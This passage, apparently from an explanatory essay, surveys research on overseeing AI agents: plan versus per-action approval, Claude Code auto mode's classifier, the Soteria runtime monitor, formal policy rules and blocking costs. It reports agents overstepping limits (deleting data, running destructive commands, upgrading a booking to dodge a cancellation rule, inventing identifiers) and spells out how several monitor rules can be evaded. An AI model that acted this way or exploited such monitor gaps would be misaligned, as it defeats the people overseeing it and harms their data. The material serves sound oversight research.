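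In one flawed plan, a single step contained two currency trades. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

Editing also lowered the average scores of the three correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who couldn't check the actions, and from 89% to 82% among those who could.

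The experiment didn't test why this happened. One reason is that a plan with the top score can only lose points. People may also have removed details that the assistant needed. They used "delete" 394 times, "add" 183 times and "split" 126 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. But these counts cover all six tasks, and for one flawed plan, deleting a step was the right correction.

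Even a perfect judge of plans would have missed many failures, because 235 of the 717 cases in which the assistant had a top-quality plan ended with the wrong result. Nearly half of those failures were caused by a wrong parameter.

### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

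Participants in the opening study could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have helped, because the agent made its guess only after failing to find the price.

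The next study asked people whether an agent's finished answer was right and gave them the full record along with one of three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they identified 39% of the wrong answers. The figure was 52% with a text that included citations and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

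People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The same mistake is easy to make when judging a plan, because a plan also describes a process and leaves out how the agent carries out each step.

In the last study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants made 48 judgements with each. Their accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the linked one, a difference of two judgements. The paper's figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct answers.

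With the new display, people who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. All these estimates are rough because there were so few participants.

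### Checks that couldn't reveal the defect

More checking doesn't necessarily help if the checks are too general. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two, and had a defect that the check missed in the other two. The instructions stated that the check covered only basic functions.

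Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in their checking.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
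| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, one of them by reading and editing the code.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't reveal it.

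Abstraction refinement involves asking this kind of question about a plan, namely how it might go wrong and what evidence would rule that out. The participants had running code to test, but someone reviewing a plan has to find the evidence elsewhere, for example in the cloud account or a dry run.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing their results at the halfway point.

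A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the common experience of relaxing after something goes well.

### How often do people stop a dangerous command?

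A person who approves each command can see details that a plan leaves out, if they read the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, close to the 97% in Anthropic's later figures.

Anthropic's controlled study tested whether people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

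Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the model alone.

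The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone with a real production database. Anthropic also reported the results while explaining why it was making auto mode the default. Its data from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and another model graded the harm.

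The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, agreed in August 2026 that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that the automatic review let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

A model may also find it easier to judge obviously dangerous commands than ones whose safety depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the reviewing model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwrite a branch's history. An approved plan to "delete the duplicates" could mislead a reviewing model in the same way, because it sounds like consent to whatever the agent deletes.

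Other evidence suggests that people who are careful in one part of their work may not be careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey of 201 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more than other developers for six of seven types of action.

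Uninformative prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the software approved actions automatically, often because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains.

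Some users may be replacing approval with interruption. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it would have done little to help PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

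### What happens to a model's verdict when evidence is missing?

A model can review every command, but it may also have to work from a shortened record. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how much this matters, using records of finished agent runs from four test sets:

1. Show a model the full record and ask for a verdict, such as whether the run was safe.
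2. Keep the cases in which the verdict is correct.
3. Hide part of the record and ask again.
4. Restore the exact records and ask once more.

The researchers tested seven models, each with four methods of reviewing, to see how often verdicts that were correct with the full record failed when part of it was hidden. A verdict failed if it became wrong or if the model gave no usable answer. When the researchers merged several operations into one, 31.0% of the correct verdicts failed. Showing only the result of work that one agent had passed to another caused 30.9% to fail, and replacing the early part of a run with a short marker caused 20.3% to fail. Restoring the records repaired 85.5% of all these failures but spoiled 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived.

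In a smaller test with two models and two of the test sets, the researchers hid about 25%, 50% or 75% of the evidence in one part of the run. The run itself stayed the same, and each larger cut hid everything the smaller ones hid.

| Test set and model | Failures with 25% hidden | Failures with 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 31.4% |
| AgentProcessBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5% | 29.6% |
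| ATBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| ATBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 16.9% | 22.9% |

Hiding 75% of the evidence instead of 25% raised the failure rate by only about three to eight percentage points, so most of the failures already occurred with 25% hidden. The results with 50% hidden didn't always fall between the other two. Some failures had little to do with missing evidence, since between 23% and 33% of the failed verdicts became correct when the researchers asked again with the same partial record.

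Restoring the names and order of the actions, without their parameters or results, repaired 34% to 54% of the failures, while restoring everything repaired 74% to 83%. A plan resembles the partial restoration, because it usually names the actions in order but omits parameters such as a database's address. A model that reviews a plan before execution also can't see the results, because they don't exist yet.

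The failure rate can make a cautious reviewer look worse than it is. When operations were merged, models that gave a verdict directly were wrong in 15.8% of cases and gave no verdict in 0.7%. Models that first had to identify the evidence for their verdict were wrong in 10.6% and gave no verdict in 24.0%. The comparison is rough because the two methods started with different sets of correct verdicts. Still, an overseer who gets no verdict can ask for more detail, whereas a wrong verdict may let a harmful action through.

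Many verdicts were also wrong from the start, and these rates leave them out. On ATBench, which concerns safety, the models' balanced accuracy (their average success rate across the possible verdicts) was mostly between 51% and 66% even when they had the full record.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

A short description can sometimes make a danger easier to recognise. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that models would say that `sudo rm -rf /*`, a command to delete everything on a machine, was dangerous, yet might run such commands when working as agents. They tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky.

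- Given a short description of the situation and the action, the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. One description was of an agent that deleted files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important.
- Given the detailed record of the same run, they recognised the risk 60% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.
- Placed in the same situation just before the risky action and asked to continue, they acted completely safely only 5% to 26% of the time, as judged by another model.

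Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have got a perfect score on both recognition tests. The 98% is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. The low rate of safe actions is more worrying. The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them wasn't clearly smaller for the more capable models tested. All the tested models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages may be out of date.

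The same model can still be useful as a separate reviewer. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each proposed action, using a short description of the run, and send back a critique if it found a risk. With this reviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 80% of cases, up from 18%, and GPT-4o in 72%, up from 9%. With a safety reminder in its prompt instead of a reviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in only 55% of cases.

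Leaving out detail helped the models in this study but hurt those in Sheshanarayana and Goli's. The difference may lie in which details were missing. Tang and colleagues' descriptions came from complete records and kept the fact that made the action risky, such as that nobody had checked the files. Sheshanarayana and Goli hid evidence whether or not the verdict depended on it. Harm visibility also depends on whether the description keeps the facts that determine the verdict. But an agent that wrongly believes some files are temporary will write "delete the temporary files", which leaves out the most important fact.

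### Every action or the whole plan?

The best argument for approving every action is that some mistakes appear only in the actions themselves. No plan would have included the stray `~/` that erased a Mac user's home directory. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, the assistant had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but usually chose the wrong itinerary. Only 22% to 23% of people who could check each action ended up with the right trip, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. They concluded that involving people during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

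Reading every command carefully isn't always enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. The effect of `terraform destroy`, for example, depends on the state file. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they review an agent's changes step by step.

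With plan approval, the reviewer makes one decision instead of dozens and has more information to base it on. In a comparison of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file edits provide the most information, while most prompts in real products show just a raw command. But the flawed plans that participants trusted in He and colleagues' study were also detailed.

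None of these studies asked people to find the same dangers in plans and in single commands, so we don't know which method catches more. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in 20. A plan reviewer who caught one danger in 10 would do better than that, but only with dangers that the plan reveals.

Combining the two seems better than choosing between them. The engineer could approve the plan for the cloud account, let the agent read whatever it needs, and then approve the exact list of resources just before the deletion. Making two decisions should also be less tiring than making 50. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers some support for confirming at intermediate points. In its experiment with 48 people, this cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% strongly preferred it. The experiment did not measure safety.

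A reviewing model could check the remaining commands and ask the engineer when consent is unclear, since people know better than the model what they meant to allow. The engineer would still have to check the 12 identifiers against the log, because people can trust a list of plausible names as easily as a plausible plan.

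## Can software hold an agent to what was approved?

Once the engineer has checked the 12 identifiers, something still has to stop the agent from deleting a thirteenth resource. A runtime monitor is software that checks each tool call against rules before letting it run. It can enforce a limit regardless of what the agent believes or intends. But somebody has to write the limit correctly, and the agent's calls have to pass through the monitor.

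### A plan that software can check

Most plan modes produce prose, which a program can't verify. *Soteria* describes a system in which the agent writes its plan in a small programming language instead. The system needs two kinds of rules, which people prepare once for each area of work, such as airline bookings.

A tool contract covers a single tool. Its precondition is what must be true of the inputs, and its postcondition is what the tool guarantees about the result. For instance, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

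A policy rule covers the whole trace. One airline rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown any of its flights. In logical notation, with c′ ≺ c meaning that c′ came before c:

∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ reservation(c′) = reservation(c) ∧ result(c′) = true

One rule requires every cancellation to follow a call to the No-Flown tool that returned "true" for the same reservation. Other rules restrict where a value can come from. A refund amount, for example, has to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the model can't make one up.

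The plan is a guarded transition system. It has states and steps, like the transition systems behind the four soundness conditions, and each step makes at most one tool call. Guards, which are yes-or-no conditions on the data collected so far, decide which step comes next. In the paper's main example, a passenger asks to cancel a reservation and the agent writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
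2. Work out how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan omits the flown-status check, so a passenger who booked this morning and has already flown the first leg could still cancel. A human reviewer could easily miss this and approve the plan.

Before any tool runs, an automatic verifier checks three things:

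- Contracts: every call, on every path through the plan, meets its tool's precondition.
- Progress: the agent can reach every state and never gets stuck. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" pass because they cover every case.
- Policy: every path obeys every policy rule.

For the policy check, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path, numbered in order. At the end of the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the plan breaks the rule. The verifier reports which rule was broken and the agent rewrites the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments. Together, these checks establish plan safety, but only for the harms that the rules describe.

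Long procedures are hard to write correctly in one go, so the system keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard jobs such as cancellations and refunds. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed every check when the library was available, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

### When the agent leaves the verified plan

The agent that carries out a verified plan is still a language model, and it may do something else. Soteria therefore adds a runtime monitor, which handles each proposed call as follows:

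1. Check the inputs against the tool's precondition.
2. Add the call to the trace so far and test whether this would break a rule. If so, block the call and tell the agent why.
3. After the call, compare the result with the postcondition. A mismatch ends the run, because it means the contract was wrong and the proof about the plan may be worthless.
4. At the end of the task, look for unfinished duties, such as reading a file back after writing it.

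If the agent tries to cancel without checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent can then run the check and try again.

The system has two modes. In guided mode, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it may make any call that doesn't break a rule. In strict mode, it may make only the calls that the plan allows next. If the passenger also asks about a second reservation, guided mode lets the agent look it up, while strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan has no such step.

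Only strict mode holds the agent to the plan. Guided mode enforces the rules but treats the plan as advice, so a harmful call that no rule forbids will run even if it wasn't in the approved plan. The published results come from guided mode.

The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent carried out without breaking a rule.

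| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 54% |
| Plan with verification | 80% | 56% |
| Verification and sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| Verification, sub-plans and monitor | 100% | 100% |

Verifying the plans barely changed how often the agents broke rules. Some plans may not have passed every check, because the system uses a partly verified plan when it runs out of retries. Even so, with verification and sub-plans in place, Gemini broke a rule in 42% of tasks, and adding the monitor reduced this to zero.

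### What does 100% conformance cover?

The full experiment used 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of longer jobs with files, documents and a terminal. *Soteria* reports no violations in any task with any of the four models. The researchers compared this with an unprotected agent, a system in which a language model judges each call, and two rule-based monitors. None of these completed more than 93% of tasks without a violation on any test set. The next table shows this share for the best of the four alternatives, then for Soteria.

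| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50%, 60% | 20%, 35% | 2%, 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36%, 62% | 39%, 46% | 2%, 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30%, 70% | 32%, 56% | 5%, 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56%, 88% | 47%, 90% | 12%, 19% |

Some of the gain came from agents acting more readily. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. A plan that specified the change solved this problem.

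The gains in task success are less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, the best of the three alternatives in those runs, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 also cost more with planning, about $0.80 compared with $0.32 for the unprotected agent, although Toolathlon tasks became cheaper.

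The conformance figure follows almost automatically from the design, because the scoring used the same 98 rules that the monitor enforces. A lower figure would have meant that the monitor was broken. The researchers also fixed some incorrect rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The guarantee holds only if the contracts describe what the tools really do, every relevant call goes through the monitor, and the rules are right.

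Several of the published rules are weaker than the policies they stand for:

- Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in either case.
- Agents must not delete production resources in Kubernetes. The rule looks for "prod" in the name of the resource's group, so a group called "live" has no protection.
- A database deletion must specify which rows to delete. The rule only looks for the word WHERE, so `DELETE FROM customers WHERE true` satisfies it and empties the table.
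- Destructive terminal commands are forbidden. The rule looks for four spellings, including the `rm -rf` that wiped a Mac user's home directory, but `rm -r -f ~/` would get past it.

One run by an unprotected agent shows a less obvious gap. Asked to cancel two reservations, the agent first upgraded one to business class, because the airline lets business passengers cancel. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but none of the 24 airline rules forbids it. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked the flown status and then cancelled would apparently comply with the rules. Harm visibility fails in all of these cases, because the monitor can detect only the harms its rules describe.

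### Which steps may an agent add?

Strict mode blocks harmless extra calls, and guided mode allows any extra call that breaks no rule. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system between the two, which lets the agent add supporting calls but not change the plan's main actions.

In their example, a user wants weather forecasts for Paris and Nice on the coming Monday, and for Nice again on Tuesday. A language model turns each forecast into a goal. A conventional planning program then works out the order of the calls from a list of each tool's inputs and outputs. The planner records only whether it has coordinates and a date, not which city or day they are for, so its five-step plan has one city lookup, one date calculation and three forecasts.

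During execution, the agent finds that it also needs the coordinates of Nice and the date of Tuesday, and proposes two more calls. The software accepts an addition only if it meets three conditions:

- It contains at most four calls.
- Each call helps to supply something that a remaining main action needs.
- The rest of the plan still works afterwards.

The agent can't use an addition to insert, remove or reorder forecasts. Shrestha and colleagues prove that every run that reaches its goals corresponds to a valid plan in the abstract model, whatever the language models propose. This gives an overseer more than the usual guarantee in hierarchical planning, that at least one refinement works. But the abstract model covers little besides which kinds of information are available and which results are complete. It includes a tool's other effects only if a developer has declared them.

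The software also controls the arguments of each call. The model points to a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier result, and the software copies or converts the value, so the model never writes one itself. In the cloud account, this would stop the agent from inventing an identifier, but not from choosing the wrong one, because `orders-2` appears in the account's own list of resources. A second model judges whether a call had the right target, but only after the call, and Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that this can't undo a wrongly targeted action. This hardly matters when the call requests a weather forecast, but a deletion would already have happened.

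The system outscored an ordinary tool-using agent by 5 to 29 percentage points in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models and four test sets. These scores measure task completion, and the researchers make no claim about safety in deployment.

### Judging each action without a formal rule

Claude Code's auto mode relies on a model's judgement instead of formal rules. Anthropic describes three tiers of actions:

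1. Reading and searching run without review, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as unrestricted shell access, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

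The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets some dangerous actions through, raising the share of real overreach cases missed from 6.6% to 17%.

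The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of its calls, so neither the agent's arguments for an action nor instructions hidden in a web page reach it. By contrast, the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident read the model's reasoning.

The classifier can't tell whether the model found an identifier in a search or made it up. It is deliberately cautious about targets the user didn't name. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to somebody else.

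A classifier can handle actions that nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic instructs it to judge what a command would do, even if the agent has put the command inside a script, so it has a fair chance of stopping `rm -r -f ~/`. It might also block the business-class upgrade. But it may give different results in similar cases, and Anthropic says it can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. A formal rule is better for the cloud account, because "delete only these 12 resources" is easy to state exactly.

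### Do formal rules match what people meant?

Soteria's researchers spent a few hours on the rules for each test set, drafting them with a language model and then checking the draft clause by clause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing approaches typically have a model translate written policy into formal rules and don't validate the result. It defines a correct translation as one where the written and formal policies permit the same actions in every situation the system can reach. *PolicyBank* (2026) points out that enforcement systems are designed on the assumption that their rules are complete and correct, so they enforce flawed rules as written.

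The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this step the bottleneck. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning they described the right problem. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). In that study, models translated descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a program checked whether each translation was equivalent to a correct one.

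GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time. In 94.4% of cases, a planning program could solve the problem GPT-4o had written, but it was the right problem in only 24.8%. So in about 70% of cases, a planner would have found a working plan for the wrong task, and nothing in its output would have revealed the mistake. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on this kind of translation.

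These numbers are weak evidence about current models. They come from 2024 and from three puzzle-like settings, such as stacking blocks. Many of the errors were also formal slips, in which a model added object types that the setting didn't have. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these slips. The survey gives the claim its lowest certainty rating, Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to be substantially different.

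Newer results are much better, though on narrower tasks. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals written by video game testers. All six got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a system using GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four planning test sets and over 90% in the fourth. These solve rates measure whether the plans worked, not directly whether the translations were faithful.

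Even if each safety rule were 96% likely to be correct, someone would still have to check the set. If each of the 24 airline rules had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.96²⁴, or about 62%. A few dozen rules are manageable to read. A reviewer can test each one by looking for a harmful action it would allow, and might notice that `WHERE true` satisfies the database rule.

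### What does blocking cost?

A monitor that blocks harmful calls may also prevent useful work. The survey describes a "verifier tax" and reports that in one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes. The study itself supports a weaker conclusion than the survey draws from it.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, gave airline and retail service tasks to two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the agent acted freely. In another, the same model also served as a verifier that checked each action against the policy and sent rejected ones back for revision. An audit then separated the correct results reached safely from those that involved a violation.

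| Model and tasks | Safe and correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, with verifier | Correct but unsafe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Almost no task ended safely and correctly even without a verifier, and adding one never lowered that share. The study therefore doesn't show that blocking caused the poor results. The 94% applies to one model on the retail tasks and counts proposed actions, not tasks. After three rejections in a row, the software let the last proposal through. An agent that got an unsafe action through this way would add three successful interceptions and one violation to the counts, although only 28 runs reached this limit.

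Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in retail involved made-up identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. That agent had no verifier, so being blocked can't have led it to invent the name. The survey also rates the verifier-tax claim Very Low, as it does seven of its nine main claims, and rates the other two Moderate.

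The increase in computation is clearer, with agents processing 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text when a planner and verifier were added. Sah and colleagues also estimate that the agent failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. They suggest having software check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result, but they didn't test this. Like the cited sources in capability-grounded planning, the check would stop "John Doe" but not `orders-2`.

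Blocking seems to reduce task completion less when the agent has another way forward. Soteria's agents had a plan to return to, and they completed more tasks without violations than the alternatives. The survey also describes Agent-C, which makes a model produce a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Soteria lowered Claude Opus 4.6's overall completion rate on Toolathlon, ignoring violations, from 30% to 19%.

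Blocking an action partway through an operation can cause damage, for example after an agent has deleted a shop's old prices but before it has loaded the new ones. Checking the whole sequence before it starts makes this less likely.

### An approval that binds

The engineer originally approved the words "delete the duplicates". A version that software can enforce has four parts:

1. Targets: the agent may delete the 12 resources with the listed identifiers. The engineer has matched each one to the log of the accidental second run of the set-up script.
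2. Permission: the agent gets a new credential that can list the account's resources and delete those 12, and can do nothing else. The engineer removes all other credentials from its reach.
3. Limit: software outside the agent counts the deleted resources and withdraws the credential after 12.
4. Backup: before the first deletion, a separate service copies the production data to an account that the agent can't access, and the engineer tests that the copy can be restored.

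The core of the approval can be written as a rule over traces that every deletion has a target on the list of 12 and comes after a confirmed backup. An expiry time and a check for new dependencies would protect the approval against later changes.

| Part | Soundness condition it serves | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 identifiers, matched to the log | Start match, because the plan assumes that these 12 are duplicates; harm visibility, because any other loss now counts as harm | Correct an error in the log |
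| Permission to delete only those 12 | Step coverage | Restrict other people, or a credential that the engineer overlooked |
| At most 12 deletions | Step coverage, as a backstop | Distinguish duplicates from production |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | None | Prevent an outage |

Plan safety needs no separate part, because the only change in the plan is to delete resources on the list.

The restricted permission provides most of the protection. If the agent tries to delete everything whose name ends in "-2", the permission blocks the deletion of `orders-2`. If the agent tries to delete the older resource of each pair, the permission blocks all 12 deletions. If the agent runs `terraform destroy` on all 40 resources, the command can remove only the duplicates before it fails.

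The limit of 12 deletions would be weak protection on its own. It would let an agent delete the older resource of each pair, since that takes exactly 12 deletions. It would stop `terraform destroy` partway, but the first 12 resources deleted might all be in production. The limit helps only if somebody has made the credential too broad, and it has to count resources rather than commands, since one command can delete many resources.

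The cloud provider's permission system is a better place to enforce the list than a monitor that reads the agent's commands. An agent with a shell can write the same deletion in many ways, but each version results in a request to the same account. This works only if the provider can restrict a credential by both resource and operation, which Railway's tokens may not have allowed.

The backup does not help meet any of the four conditions, because production could still disappear, if only for a few hours. It supports the weaker claim that nobody loses production data permanently. The agent must not have access to the backup, because otherwise a single deletion could erase it along with production, as happened with PocketOS's backups and DataTalks.Club's automatic snapshots.

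Some harms remain possible. One of the 12 duplicates may be a network that a production server has started using without anyone recording it, so deleting it would take the website down even though all 28 production resources still exist. A colleague or an automatic process could delete a production resource while the agent is working. Because the approval doesn't cover what the agent does with information, the agent could also publish the list of resources, which would help an attacker. The approval also doesn't make the agent finish the job.
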